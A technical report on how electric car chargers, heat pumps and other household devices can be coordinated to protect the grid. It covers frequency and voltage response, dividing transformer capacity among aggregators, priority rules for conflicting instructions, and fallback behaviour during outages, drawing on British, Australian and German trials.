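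The limit on *K* applies to the whole fleet. A slope that is safe with 300,000 chargers can become unstable with 600,000, just as an aggregator's safe reaction to prices depends on how many others are reacting. A manufacturer can't test for this with one charger. Whoever writes the rule has to choose settings that are safe for the largest fleet and lowest grid inertia expected during the equipment's lifetime, or make sure the settings can be changed later.

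Some devices, such as simple water heaters, can only be on or off. They can still respond gradually as a group if each switches off at its own threshold, chosen at random between 49.3 and 49.8 Hz, so that more switch off as frequency falls. When frequency recovers, they should switch back on at random times over several minutes, because many switching on too early could make it fall again.

### Brief faults and limits on ramps

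A short circuit on a high-voltage line lowers the voltage over a wide area, usually for about a tenth of a second, until protective equipment disconnects the line. A device rides through the fault if it stays connected and carries on afterwards. The solar farms that cut their output in Texas in 2021 failed to do so.

The danger with car chargers is that many could stop at once, leaving the grid with a sudden surplus of power. In the CrowdFlex comparison group, about 15 per cent of cars were charging between 11 pm and 3 am. If the same were true of all 1.8 million battery cars and every charger stopped, demand would fall by about 1.9 GW. Without any response, frequency would reach 50.5 Hz in about a second. A real fault would affect only part of the country, so the drop in demand would be smaller today, but the number of cars is growing.

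The rule for power cuts and the rule for faults conflict. After a long power cut, devices should restart at random times. After a dip of a tenth of a second, they should resume immediately, because a random wait of up to ten minutes would leave the grid without that demand while it recovers. DESNZ's proposed restart behaviour sets no minimum duration for a power loss, so a manufacturer could apply the random delay in both cases. The guidance should set one, perhaps a second or two, below which the device resumes without the delay.

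Instead of starting at full power after a random delay, each device can follow a ramp limit, which makes it raise its power slowly. Over ten minutes, both methods produce the same total ramp. A ramp limit suits batteries, which can start from almost zero power. Car chargers cannot, because the charging standard sets a minimum of 6 amps, about a fifth of the 32 amps that a 7 kW charger supplies. If 10 GW of chargers began ramping at the same moment, their demand would first jump by nearly 2 GW. A random start is therefore better for cars, and a ramp limit is useful mainly for changes while the car is already charging.

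### Europe's connection codes

In the European Union, these requirements belong in the connection codes, which set the technical conditions for joining the grid. The codes in force date from 2016 and mostly concern generators and large consumers. In December 2023 ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, recommended revisions that would bring in electric cars, their chargers and heat pumps. Among other things, these devices would have to stay connected through disturbances and use less power when frequency falls too far. ACER's recommendation has no legal force until the European Commission adopts it.

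Germany paid to correct solar panels that were already installed. Similarly, every car and heat pump sold before a requirement takes effect may need a refit later, or may run with whatever settings its manufacturer chose. Great Britain is outside the EU, but many of the same manufacturers supply both markets, so a European standard would probably influence what British households buy.

### Reading the voltage on the street

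Grid frequency is nearly the same everywhere, so a device can't use it to detect an overload on one street. Voltage is a partial guide because it falls along a cable as the homes on it draw more current. A charger can measure voltage before responding to a low price.

As an invented example, suppose the voltage at the far end of a cable is 235 V before any cars charge, and each 7 kW charger there lowers it by 1.5 V. Twenty chargers at full power would take it down to 205 V, below the British minimum of about 216 V. If each charger instead follows a rule to use full power above 225 V and reduce it steadily to zero at 216 V, the twenty settle at about half power each. This holds the voltage at around 220 V, and no charger needs data on how many others there are.

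As with frequency, an on/off threshold would be a mistake. All the chargers would stop when the voltage fell, the voltage would recover, and they would all start again.

Voltage control is also unfair to homes at the far end of a cable. Voltage drops most there, so their cars' charging slows first, while cars close to the transformer keep charging at full power. A transformer can also overheat while the voltage beside it still looks normal, particularly if the cars are clustered nearby, so protecting it takes a limit on the street's total load. Somebody has to divide that limit among the companies whose customers live there.

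## Giving each aggregator a share of limited network capacity

A network operator can keep a street's load under its transformer's rating without running the aggregators' fleets itself. It can add a charge to electricity at busy hours, pay aggregators to spread their customers' demand, or set a limit that devices must stay within.

| Method | What the network operator needs to know | Who bears the risk | How it fails |
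|---|---|---|---|
| Local prices that vary by half-hour | How strongly each fleet reacts to price | The network operator, if too few cars move | The price has no effect, or every fleet moves to the same new half-hour |
| Payment for staying within a share | Each aggregator's past and current demand | Mostly the network operator, since an aggregator can lose only its payment | Retail tariffs are worth more than the payment, or aggregators leave |
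| Payment that depends on the total load | The load on the transformer, nearly live | Aggregators, because rivals' choices change their income | Every fleet moves into the same spare capacity |
| Binding limit | The transformer's rating, its other load and the devices connected | Customers, whose devices run more slowly | Devices exceed the limit, or poor data makes it wrong |
| Throttling by the network operator | The load on the transformer, plus a control link to each home | Customers | The guaranteed minimums add up to more than the transformer can carry |

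### A network price on top of the wholesale price

UK Power Networks tested local prices in a project called Shift 2.0, which ended in September 2024. In April 2024, the company saw cars on Octopus Energy's most popular smart tariff start charging during the early-evening peak because plentiful wind had made wholesale electricity cheap.

The company considered a payment for local flexibility and an incentive based on capacity before choosing a price per kWh that could change every half-hour. It sent the prices a day ahead to Octopus and ev.energy, which combined them with wholesale prices and other information to schedule charging for the roughly 2,000 cars taking part. UK Power Networks' *Shift 2.0* reports that the signal could cut car charging in peak periods by up to 35 per cent. A presentation of the results, UK Power Networks' *Shift 2.0* (2024), adds that charging moved even when wholesale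 prices were most attractive, and that the signal seemed to cost about as much as paying for flexibility directly.

The same price had more effect on Octopus's software than on ev.energy's. Octopus's program minimizes the total of wholesale price and network charges, so an extra network charge directly affects its calculation. ev.energy's program follows time-of-use tariffs or the carbon intensity of the grid, which probably explains its weaker response. Suppliers and aggregators also told UK Power Networks that they consider other factors, including the services they sell to the system operator. The network operator therefore can't tell how far a given price will move demand unless it knows how each company's software works, and any company can change its software.

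The trial also lasted only two to three months, and UK Power Networks revised the price several times, first to fix technical faults and then to make it more effective. UK Power Networks had not automated the pricing or worked out in detail how companies would join, and it expects no benefits without a follow-up project. The 35 per cent is the best result, so a planner should count on less.

Prices also have what the Energy Networks Association's *Is randomised delay from smart chargers a long-term solution?* calls a cliff-edge effect. If electricity costs 8p per kWh at 2 a.m. and 9p at 3 a.m., a surcharge of 0.5p at 2 a.m. changes nothing, because 2 a.m. is still cheaper. A surcharge of 2p moves every car to 3 a.m., and the peak moves with them. The operator could spread out the charging by giving different cars different prices, but then neighbours would pay different amounts for electricity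 used in the same hour.

### Paying aggregators to stay within a band

After finding the peak at one in the morning, Samende and colleagues proposed paying aggregators to avoid creating one. Their scheme works as follows.

1. The network operator allocates each aggregator part of the transformer's capacity, based on its customers' past demand and current conditions on the network.
2. The aggregator schedules its customers' devices to keep their total between 40 and 70 per cent of that allocation. Below 40 per cent, capacity goes to waste. Above 70 per cent there is little room for surprises, and above 100 per cent the transformer may overload.
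3. The operator pays a flat fee for every kWh the customers use within the allocation.
4. If the aggregator exceeds its allocation in a settlement period, the operator can withhold part of the payment. It can waive this if the network was not congested.
5. The operator pays a further reward if the aggregator's demand has become more even than it used to be.

SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services Allocated Capacity Detailed Design* (2024) gives an example with indicative numbers. In it, an aggregator's customers used the most electricity between 17:30 and 18:00 on 24 January 2024, when they drew 71 kWh. That is an average of 142 kW, which becomes the aggregator's limit, provided that all the limits together leave enough reserve on the transformer. The aggregator earns 1p for each kWh its customers use within the limit, so a day's use of 1,855 kWh, all within the limit, earns £18.55. On another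 day the customers use 1,894 kWh, of which 39 kWh is over the limit. SSEN deducts 40p for each kWh over the limit, or £15.60, which leaves £2.95.

SSEN measures evenness by dividing the customers' total use by what they would have used at their peak rate all day. At the peak rate of 71 kWh per half-hour, they would have used 3,408 kWh, so their actual use of 1,855 kWh gives 54 per cent. If the aggregator cuts its peak half-hour to 47 kWh without changing the total, the figure rises to 82 per cent. SSEN counts improvements only up to 80 per cent, so it pays for 26 percentage points at 40p each, or £10.40.

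These payments don't match the target band very well. A kWh earns the same penny whether the aggregator is at 50 or 95 per cent of its allocation, so the flat fee doesn't reward staying under 70 per cent. The fee also rises with consumption, which is odd for a scheme meant to relieve a transformer. The deduction can only reduce the payment to zero, so it no longer deters overuse once the payment is gone. In SSEN's example, going 46 kWh over the limit cancels a whole day's fee. Thirteen cars charging at full power for half an hour would use that much.

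### What happened in real homes

Samende and colleagues say in their abstract that they demonstrate a real-life implementation of the scheme, but their conclusion leaves real-time implementation to future work. They give measurements for the herding but none for the remedy. Better evidence comes from the live trials that followed between December 2024 and June 2025, described in Energy Systems Catapult's *Innovative demand management for Net Zero networks*. The trials involved 165 homes scattered around the country, with electric cars, heat pumps or storage heaters. Engineers fed the homes' live consumption into a simulated street, then sent signals back to the real devices.

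Most households noticed little or no change in comfort. Storage heaters that were free to shift their running times cut their peak demand by about a third within a day. But the local signals often had little effect on when devices ran, because retail tariffs gave a far stronger incentive. The Catapult gives typical prices of about 9p per kWh overnight and 33p at peak times, while SSEN's flat fee was 1p per kWh. Charging a car with 8 kWh overnight instead of at peak times therefore saves its owner £1.92, while the aggregator earns 8p from the fee.

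In June 2025 some of the car owners let their software schedule charging as if they had a flat tariff. Their peak charging load fell by up to about 50 per cent. This shows how much the cheap hours bunch cars together, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the payment, since a flat tariff alone would spread charging out. Some of the charging also moved into the evening, when other household demand is high. The baseline was measured between test periods, when the weather and people's habits may have differed.

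Meter data from SSEN's areas shows that tariffs already have a strong effect on when customers use electricity. *Assessing Flexibility Activity in SSEN’s Licence Areas phase 2* (Madrid and Verma, 2026) reports that customers of two suppliers used 39 per cent of their electricity between midnight and six in the morning, compared with 14 per cent for a standard household. The roughly 60,000 homes in the study probably include many early adopters, so the national figure will be lower for now.

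SSEN also tried a payment that depends on the whole transformer's load. Its *Demand Diversification Services Dynamic Congestion Response Detailed Design* (2024) sets out illustrative prices. Aggregators earn 2p per kWh when the transformer is 50 to 70 per cent loaded, earn nothing between 80 and 90 per cent, and lose 50p per kWh above 110 per cent. An aggregator could shift the charging of all its own cars and still lose income because a rival had added load in the same half-hour. It would learn the final price only after the month ended. SSEN limits this risk by never asking an aggregator to pay, and by publishing the transformer's load within about a minute.

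That live data could cause its own problems, because every aggregator would see the same gap and they could all fill it at the same time. SSEN's *Demand Diversification Services* (2024) reports that participants in a simulation workshop had already warned of "Herding and Hunting". Hunting is repeated overshoot, which price feedback can also cause. This version proved complicated to operate in the live trial, and the Catapult recommends controlling devices a day ahead instead. It found the fixed allocation simpler and more predictable.

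Both schemes are voluntary, and SSEN asks in the same presentation what would happen if users withdrew and the diversity were lost. A network operator that had put off replacing a transformer would then need a new one quickly.

### Limits that devices have to obey

Australia has the most experience with binding limits because it has so much rooftop solar. SA Power Networks (2025), South Australia's network operator, reports that 45 per cent of homes in the state have solar panels. The panels add up to 3 GW, while the state's average demand is 1.5 GW. On sunny days too much power flows out of homes, and the older solution was a low fixed cap on every home's exports. A dynamic operating envelope replaces this cap with a limit that changes through the day.

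To calculate the limit, the operator estimates how much power the network can carry, allows for the demand and generation it doesn't control, and divides what is left. As an invented example, suppose a 200 kW transformer serves sixty homes with solar panels and some without. At noon the homes without panels use 40 kW. The solar homes can then export 240 kW in total, or 4 kW each, because the other homes use 40 kW and the remaining 200 kW can flow back through the transformer. If the other homes' demand rises to 100 kW, the limit rises to 5 kW. In practice, the limit also has to keep the voltage within range.

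The operator publishes the limit on a server. The home's inverter, which converts the panels' output for household use, reads the limit and adjusts to it. SA Power Networks' *Flexible Exports for Solar PV Trial Final Report* (2024) describes how two network operators connected their own calculations to the same type of server through a common interface. Owners of inverters that could not read the limits used a small gateway device.

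Customers seem to lose little under flexible export limits. *How rapid implementation of flexible exports could maximise rooftop solar* (2024), by the energy-finance research institute IEEFA, cites modelling by SA Power Networks in which the limit falls below 10 kW only 2 per cent of the time, or about 175 hours a year. The old fixed limit was 5 kW.

Enforcement starts at installation, when the installer registers the inverter with SA Power Networks and has to test on site that it responds. According to PV Tech's *SolarEdge becomes first vendor to meet South Australia's Dynamic Export regulations*, the state's rules let a home that doesn't comply export only 1.5 kW, which gives the owner a reason to comply. In 2023 SA Power Networks also introduced automated warnings for installers. Vorrath (2023), in *Three strikes and out*, reported that an installer whose compliance stayed below 90 per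 cent for 21 days after the first warning would face restrictions on new applications.

This seems to have worked. SA Power Networks' *Consumer Energy Resource Compliance for Small-Embedded Generation 2026* puts compliance at 90 per cent, up from about 40 per cent in 2022. The programme concentrated on finished paperwork, registration and tests, so the figure is weaker evidence that inverters keep to their limits on an ordinary sunny day. The operator still plans to investigate older sites and inverters with the wrong voltage settings.

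A limit can also be wrong, for example when poor data about the network bias it. Geth, a researcher at the University of Queensland, notes in the presentation *Dynamic operating envelopes* that most Australian schemes have modelled the medium-voltage network but very few have modelled the low-voltage wires in the street. Customers' rights and the auditing of limits also remain open questions. The Energy Networks Association describes Australia as already using envelopes for car charging. That seems premature, because the *DEIP Dynamic Operating Envelopes Workstream Outcomes Report* from ARENA, the country's renewable energy agency, concentrates on exports and treats cars and water heaters as a possible later use.

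Companies can still compete within the limits a network operator sets. SA Power Networks' *MAS Trial Report* (2026) describes a trial in which electricity retailers paid customers to let them turn down rooftop solar when wholesale prices were negative. In congested areas, the retailers' software had to work alongside the operator's limits. The retailers decided when it was profitable to turn down the panels, while the operator decided only how much power the network could take.

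### Throttling in Germany

Germany uses a blunter method. Since January 2024, section 14a of its energy law has let network operators reduce the power of heat pumps, car chargers and similar large devices when the local network is close to overload. In return, customers pay lower network fees and, according to the energy firm Corrently, operators may no longer refuse to connect such a device for lack of capacity. *FAQ § 14a EnWG* (2025), from the municipal utility Stadtwerke Bamberg, explains that the rule exists because these devices draw a lot of power and tend to run at the same time.

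Each device keeps a guaranteed minimum of 4.2 kW, enough to charge a car at a little over half speed. The operator can control devices directly or send one limit to the home's energy management system. VDE FNN's *Zielbild zur Steuerung in der Niederspannung* ("Target model for control in low-voltage networks") explains that direct control ignores any solar power the home is producing, while a single limit applies only to what the home draws from the grid, so the car can use the home's solar power on top of that.

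Throttling needs no agreement with aggregators and works the same way whatever software they use. That makes it a good last resort, but aggregators can't plan around it, and their customers get slower charging. The fee reductions meant to compensate customers have also been slow to arrive. The federal regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reports in its circular *Rundschreiben 4/2026* (2026) that it threatened two network operators with penalties for failing to implement the reductions properly, and gave them until 30 September 2026 to comply.

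### Dividing 255 kW among three aggregators

Suppose a 315 kW transformer carries 60 kW of ordinary load at one in the morning, and 60 cars are plugged in. Aggregator A steers 30 of them, B steers 20 and C steers 10. If they all charged at 7 kW, the total load would be 480 kW. Cutting charging by 35 per cent, the best result in UK Power Networks' trial, would reduce the total to 333 kW, still above the transformer's rating. Germany's minimum of 4.2 kW per car would bring it to 312 kW, just within the rating, but one more car would exceed it.

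If a binding limit divides the 255 kW left for cars equally, each of the sixty cars gets 4.25 kW. They can all charge at once, and a car that needs 8 kWh finishes in under two hours. Nobody loses the cheap rate, because the cars need 480 kWh between them and the transformer could supply them with 1,530 kWh during a six-hour cheap period.

Another rule divides the same 255 kW in proportion to each aggregator's highest past peak. Suppose A and C used to start all their cars together, with peaks of 210 and 70 kW, while B staggered its cars and never went above 70 kW. An auction could instead allocate the capacity for the whole cheap period. Suppose A bids 8p per kW for the 210 kW its cars can use, B bids 5p for 140 kW and C bids 3p for 70 kW. The table shows what each aggregator receives and how long its cars take to add 8 kWh.

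| Rule | A (30 cars) | B (20 cars) | C (10 cars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per car | 127.5 kW, 1.9 hours | 85 kW, 1.9 hours | 42.5 kW, 1.9 hours |
| Historic peak | 153 kW, 1.6 hours | 51 kW, 3.1 hours | 51 kW, 1.6 hours |
| Auction | 210 kW, 1.1 hours | 45 kW, 3.6 hours | Nothing |

Allocating capacity by historic use gives B a smaller share because it kept its peak low. B does best by starting all twenty cars together on one night before the next review, which raises its recorded peak to 140 kW and its share to 85 kW. If every aggregator does this, their shares become equal again, but only after they have deliberately created peaks on the transformer the rule was supposed to protect.

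SSEN's design is open to the same trick. It sets the first limit from the previous year's data, which an aggregator can't change, but it reviews the limit about every three months. In its worked example, charging about six more cars in the busiest half-hour would raise that half-hour's use from 71 to 90 kWh and the limit from 142 to 180 kW. If SSEN also used that peak as the starting point for the evenness reward, the aggregator's score would begin at 43 per cent instead of 54. Going back to its normal pattern would then earn it roughly £4.50 per payment period for no real improvement. Averaging many busy half-hours would make this harder, as would fixing the starting point before announcing the scheme.

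The auction favours whichever company earns most from each kW, which may reflect a better tariff or simply a richer company. If everyone pays the highest losing price, 5p, A pays £10.50 a night. For another £2.25 it could buy all 255 kW, leave both rivals with nothing and wait for their customers to switch. Even if A doesn't do this, its cars finish charging in just over an hour, and its capacity then goes unused while C's customers wait. An auction therefore needs a cap on each company's purchases, tied to the chargers it has plugged in, and a rule that returns unused capacity to the others.

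An equal share is harder to abuse, though an aggregator can still overstate how many cars it has. If C listed ten cars that had moved away, the share would fall to 3.6 kW per car, but C would receive about 73 kW for its ten real cars, enough to charge them all at full speed. The network operator should check each car against an electricity meter and count a car only once if two aggregators claim it. Australia largely avoids the problem by setting a limit for each home, so a company gains nothing by claiming more customers.

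The drawback is that one home cannot use a neighbour's spare capacity. An aggregator can move its share between its own cars, which helps large fleets more than small ones. Suppose the operator divides the 255 kW among all sixty registered cars, and each car is plugged in three nights a week, independently of the others. On about one night in 52, A will have more cars plugged in than it can charge at full speed. The same will happen to B on about one night in 26 and to C on about one in 13. Letting aggregators lend each other unused capacity would narrow that gap.

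CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, makes a broader criticism of equal shares, the usual practice in Australia. They are simple to run, but they can leave capacity unused and ignore differences in people's circumstances. At 4.25 kW, a driver who needs 40 kWh by morning has to charge for more than nine hours, while a neighbour who needs 4 kWh finishes in under an hour. The operator could give more capacity to drivers with greater need, but it would have to rely on aggregators' reports, and every aggregator would have a reason to claim that its customers' needs were urgent.

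Equal shares per car also stop working when the street is busy. A charger needs at least 6 amps, or about 1.4 kW, so once ordinary load passes roughly 232 kW there isn't enough capacity left for sixty cars to charge at once. Each aggregator then has to charge its cars in turns, which it can do only if the limit applies to its whole fleet rather than to each car.

The operator should also expect some devices to exceed their limits. If six of the sixty chargers ignored the limit and ran at 7 kW, the load would reach about 332 kW. Lowering the other chargers' share to 3.9 kW each would bring the load back to the rating, but their cars would take about ten minutes longer to charge. Limits across the country should not all rise at the same minute, because that could cause a sudden jump in national demand.

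## Deciding which instruction a device obeys, and what it does when none arrives

A capacity limit protects a transformer only if every charger gives it priority over other instructions. One car may receive instructions from its owner, the carmaker's app, a timer in the charger, an aggregator and a home energy system, and each source may lack information about the others. Engineers call the rule that decides which instruction a device follows primacy. Devices also need a fallback for when instructions stop arriving.

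### How instructions conflict

On a sunny afternoon, a village with many solar panels can generate more power than its transformer can send out, so the local network operator wants the village's cars to charge. If a power station elsewhere in the country fails at the same time, NESO wants demand to fall everywhere, including in the village, and the same cars get opposite orders.

Conflicts inside a home are harder to see. Some home energy systems try to export nothing, because a household usually earns less for the electricity it sells than it pays for what it buys. Suppose an aggregator tells a home battery to discharge 3 kW during a national shortage. The home system detects 3 kW leaving the house and starts charging the car at 3 kW to use it up. A meter on the battery would show that the battery had obeyed, but the grid would receive no extra power.

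Schedules can clash too. If a carmaker's app lets the car charge only between 1 am and 5 am, and the charger supplies power only between 11 pm and 2 am, the car charges for one hour and gains 7 kWh from a 7 kW charger, however much the driver needs. If the app treats the missing charge as a fault and keeps sending new start commands, the car may start and stop for the rest of the night.

### How one car's dispute could become an oscillation

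Sygensys describes an aggregator that kept switching a car's charging on while the home's own controls kept switching it off to protect the main fuse. This repeated switching slows or prevents charging and wears out the charger.

Suppose the fuse allows 23 kW and the house is already using 18 kW. The car adds 7 kW, bringing the total to 25 kW, so the home system stops it at once. The load returns to 18 kW, which is below the limit, so the home system lifts its block. A minute later the aggregator detects that the car isn't charging and sends the start command again. The cycle repeats until the house uses less power, for example because someone turns off the oven. Both controllers are working as designed, but each is responding to a situation that the other has already changed.

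The home system can end the cycle by checking that there is enough capacity to charge the car before it lets charging start, or by allowing the car 5 kW. The aggregator can help by waiting longer after each refusal.

The effect on the grid depends on the timing of the retries. Suppose 30,000 cars are stuck in this cycle, each charging half the time. If the aggregator's server sends every retry in the same second, demand swings by 210 MW every minute. If it sends each car's retry at a random time, total demand typically differs from its 105 MW average by only about 0.6 MW.

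An aggregator can also order too much charging if it doesn't know about a limit. Suppose it has promised NESO 1 MW of extra charging in a district where the network operator allows only 0.8 MW. Every five minutes the aggregator finds that it is 0.2 MW short and tells more cars to start, adding 0.2 MW to its orders. After an hour it has ordered 3.4 MW. When the network operator lifts the limit, demand jumps by 2.6 MW, and the aggregator has to cancel most of its orders. The network operator can prevent this by telling the aggregator about the limit.

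Sygensys warns that competing controllers could cause swings of gigawatts over a wide area. It infers this from how such controllers work, and the only cases it reports involve individual cars. Conflicts do happen beyond a single home, but in the known cases their effects cancel out instead of oscillating. The Energy Networks Association's *Primacy Rules Framework* (2025) notes that such conflicts already occur in the Local Constraint Market, a NESO service for areas where the national network is congested.

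### A ranking for devices

A ranking that every manufacturer and aggregator followed would settle most of these disputes in advance. The order below puts the device's own safety first, followed by the instructions that protect the most people.

| Rank | Instruction | Example for a car charger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical safety | Stay within the rating of the main fuse |
| 2 | Emergency orders | Stop charging because frequency is close to the point where relays cut off districts |
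| 3 | Local capacity limits | Draw no more than 4.25 kW |
| 4 | The owner's needs | Add 20 kWh by 7 am |
| 5 | Contracted services | Charge less for an hour because NESO is paying for it |
| 6 | Price saving | Use the cheapest half-hours |

Each instruction should narrow the range of power the charger may use, so that lower-ranked parties still have some choice. At 2 am a 7 kW charger can draw anything from 0 to 7 kW. The house is using 18 kW of its 23 kW limit, which cuts the charger's maximum to 5 kW, and the street's limit cuts it to 4.25 kW. The owner needs 20 kWh by 7 am. At 4.25 kW the car can take only 17 kWh between 3 am and 7 am, so it has to take at least 3 kWh before 3 am. If the aggregator now asks the car to stop for an hour, the charger drops to 3 kW. At 11 pm the car could have stopped for more than three hours and still finished on time.

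Safety comes first because a fire is worse than a missed order and the charger can check its own current without a connection. An emergency order outranks the street's limit because a transformer takes time to overheat, while a falling frequency can cut off whole districts within seconds. The order should expire after perhaps half an hour so that the street's transformer doesn't burn out. Operators would be tempted to label routine requests as emergencies, so they should have to publish every emergency order.

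The street's limit takes priority over the owner's instructions because charging one more car on a fully loaded transformer can cut power to about a hundred homes. This is the hardest part of the ranking to justify to a driver, who may need the car urgently and did not cause the overload. Guaranteeing a minimum power, such as Germany's 4.2 kW, resolves most of this objection where the network can supply it.

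An owner's needs outrank a contracted service because an aggregator can use another car, but a driver usually can't. Contracts come above price savings because somebody has planned around them, while a missed cheap half-hour costs pennies. NESO therefore appears at two levels, near the top in an emergency and fifth when buying an ordinary service. Sygensys's example priority list for a home system also puts the aggregator above the tariff, but it leaves out emergency orders, the network operator's limit and the driver's departure time.

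### Owner override and first-come contracts

The simplest alternative is for the device to always obey its owner. People understand this rule, and it gives them a reason to trust the company. Sygensys cites a 2021 news report about Texans who had joined an energy-saving plan without realising that it let somebody else raise their thermostat settings. Owners who feel tricked tend to leave, which shrinks the fleet.

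On most nights, an override would do little harm because few people would use it. Sygensys worries about "panic charging", when a storm warning or news of a shortage makes many drivers press the "charge now" button. If the drivers of a tenth of the United Kingdom's 1.8 million battery cars did this over an hour, they would add about 1.3 GW of demand. Demand would rise by only 21 MW a minute, which NESO can handle, but the increase could come just when supply was short. It could also overload the electricity supply to individual streets. A better version of the button would cancel the aggregator's plan and the tariff schedule but leave the street's limit and any emergency order in force.

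Another option is for the device to obey whichever contract came first. Aggregators would know what they had sold, and investors like that certainty. Network operators already apply a similar principle to generators that accept occasional cuts in output in exchange for a connection, most commonly through a "last in, first out" rule that cuts the newest arrivals first. But a contract's date has nothing to do with how urgent an instruction is, and companies would book capacity early to hold a place. First come, first served works better as a tie-break between two services of the same rank.

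### What the British operators have agreed

The Energy Networks Association's framework covers conflicts between NESO and the network operators. Its main example is an area that already sends out as much power as its wires can carry. NESO pays for a gas engine there to generate more, and the network operator's automatic control system then cuts the output of a nearby solar farm by the same amount. NESO still pays for the gas engine's output but gets no extra power overall, and the solar farm loses sales.

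An order that relieves the local network can fail in the same way. If NESO pays the gas engine to generate less, the control system detects spare room on the wires and lets a solar farm it was holding back generate more.

The framework recommends that the network operator's order take priority when NESO's would push the local network closer to its limit, and that NESO's take priority when it would relieve the network. On a street where charging cars have overloaded the network, NESO could call for less charging but not more. If it called for less, the network operator would have to stop other devices from using the freed capacity.

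In the gas engine example, the association estimates that giving the network operator priority costs about £26 million a year, and giving NESO priority about £40 million. NESO's priority costs more because somebody first has to free capacity on the local wires and keep it unused, and NESO then has to replace the lost generation from elsewhere. When the order relieves the network, NESO's priority adds almost no running cost, although network operators would have to modify their control systems. These figures exclude the cost of new data and software, and the association is uncertain how often conflicts occur.

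The ranking also depends on prices. An Energy Networks Association (2022) study of one reserve service found that giving the system operator priority was cheapest. According to the 2025 framework, its own ranking could change if local flexibility became much cheaper or NESO had fewer alternatives.

### Who pays for a cancelled service

When the network operator's instruction takes priority, NESO has to buy the service elsewhere, probably at a higher price. The excluded provider loses a sale and gets no compensation. The association points out that some providers have full rights to use the network and may not have known about this risk when they connected. When NESO's instruction takes priority, a solar farm's output may stay reduced even though the local wires have room for more, and its connection agreement may entitle it to compensation.

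Households encounter these rules through the Demand Flexibility Service, in which NESO pays aggregators and suppliers to shift their customers' demand. From 9 April 2026, Ofgem's *Decision to approve amendments to the Terms and Conditions related to Balancing* (2026) allowed network operators to exclude individual meters. Every meter can take part unless the network operator reports a risk of conflict. The operator has to meet a high threshold to exclude a meter, and the exclusion lasts only as long as the conflict. NESO has since run 56 events, 33 to reduce demand and 23 to increase it.

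Companies that responded to the consultation wanted to know how network operators would judge the risk, and warned that unexplained exclusions would put customers off. One pointed out that the operators' day-ahead forecasts may not be reliable enough, which would encourage the operators to exclude too many homes. Ofgem approved the arrangement only as an interim measure, and told NESO and the network operators to relax over-cautious exclusions as evidence accumulates.

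An aggregator excluded the day before an event loses a sale. One excluded later can lose more, because NESO pays nothing to a provider that delivers less than 25 per cent of what it promised. An aggregator that sold 1 MW and lost 0.8 MW of it to a local limit would earn nothing for the 0.2 MW it still delivered. It would be fairer to charge the network operator for late cancellations, because it has the best information about its own wires and the charge would give it a reason to forecast them earlier. Its customers would ultimately pay, but they also avoid the cost of a bigger transformer.

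Under another NESO service, MW Dispatch, network operators report between three weeks and one day ahead which providers will be unavailable. One of these operators can update the status about every 15 seconds.

The primacy rules now have legal backing. Elexon, which handles settlement in the British market, also coordinates the local and national flexibility markets, and its Flexibility Market Rules include *Primacy Rules V2.0* (2026). Ofgem's *Licence modifications to support the Market Facilitator* (2025) oblige NESO and the network operators to follow the Flexibility Market Rules. But the Energy Networks Association's *Reformed National Pricing Call for Input (NESO) ENA Response* (April 2026) said that companies still had to develop and apply primacy rules. Elexon's programme to March 2028 still includes primacy and competing instructions, according to Energy Live News' *Elexon resets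 flexibility market plan* (2026).

The association's framework also leaves out suppliers and aggregators, although the association says they may need to be included later. It therefore doesn't cover cases where an aggregator and a carmaker's app send conflicting instructions to the same car. Manufacturers would have to resolve these conflicts by building a ranking of instruction sources into the device.

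### When instructions stop arriving

Sygensys reports that chargers generally start charging immediately when they lose contact with the company that controls them, and that the 2021 British regulations allow this. Charging immediately suits drivers, who might otherwise find an empty battery in the morning. It can be the worst option for the grid, because every car that was waiting for a cheaper hour starts charging during the communications outage.

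Suppose an aggregator with 500,000 cars loses its servers at eight in the evening. If 40 per cent of the cars are plugged in and 6 per cent are already charging, as the CrowdFlex figures suggest, 170,000 are plugged in but not charging. If they all need charge and start together, demand rises by about 1.2 GW. Delaying each car by a random time of up to ten minutes would turn this into a ramp of about 120 MW a minute, which NESO could probably manage, but the charging would still fall in the evening peak. Without the delay, an aggregator with about 750,000 cars could cause a step as large as the 1.8 GW loss that NESO plans for.

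| Fallback | Effect on the driver | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Charge now | A full battery, perhaps at a high price | A surge at whatever hour the outage begins |
| Stop and wait | Possibly an empty battery | A sudden drop, then a jump when the connection returns |
| Finish the last schedule | The car is ready as planned | No change until the schedule runs out |
| Use a night schedule stored in the charger | The car is usually ready | Little change if each charger has its own start time |

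Stopping is also risky, because at two in the morning, when about 15 per cent of the cars are charging, the same aggregator's fleet would cut demand by about 525 MW at once. The best choice is for each charger to finish its last schedule, then switch to a stored one with a random start time and reduced power. Chargers should also ignore interruptions of a few minutes, a practice Sygensys calls event ride-through. When the connection returns, the aggregator should update its cars in small groups so that they don't all change together.

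Cars that discharge into the grid need a different fallback. If they keep discharging, their owners may return to empty batteries, but if 257,000 of them stop at the same moment, the grid loses 1.8 GW. Each car should instead reduce its output over several minutes, starting at a random time, and stop early if its battery reaches the owner's reserve.

### Outages that have happened

Device fleets and the services they depend on sometimes fail. Sygensys cites a faulty software update in January 2016 that drained the batteries of Nest smart thermostats and left some owners without heating. In December 2021 a failure at Amazon Web Services, which hosts software for many companies, took well-known services offline for two hours. Survey data from that year suggested that nearly 15 million people in the United Kingdom had lost broadband for three hours or more in the previous twelve months.

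These cases show that a common failure can reach many homes, but Sygensys doesn't link any of them to a grid disturbance. The Nest fault stopped heating from running, so houses got colder and demand on the grid fell, whereas a charger that falls back to full power raises demand. The grid would have been at risk later if all the heating had come back on at once.

A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few devices first. If an aggregator with 500,000 cars updates 1 per cent of them and waits a full night before updating the rest, a fault that starts every updated charger adds at most 35 MW. Waiting overnight also lets the company find errors that appear only when the cheap-rate period begins.

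NESO's second study in 2022 recommended extending the standard for secure operation of the grid to cover "digital contingencies", such as the failure of an aggregator's computers or an internet provider. This is sensible because the standard currently covers mainly failures of power stations and cables. To apply the extended standard, NESO would need to know how many cars depend on each aggregator and which aggregators share a cloud service.

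### Recovery after a blackout

After a long power cut, water heaters and car chargers restart along with heat pumps, because tanks have cooled and cars have missed their charge. Engineers call the combined surge cold load pickup. Sygensys quotes UK Power Networks' Cold Start project, which forecast that peak demand after an outage could be more than double its normal level when 32 per cent of cars are electric.

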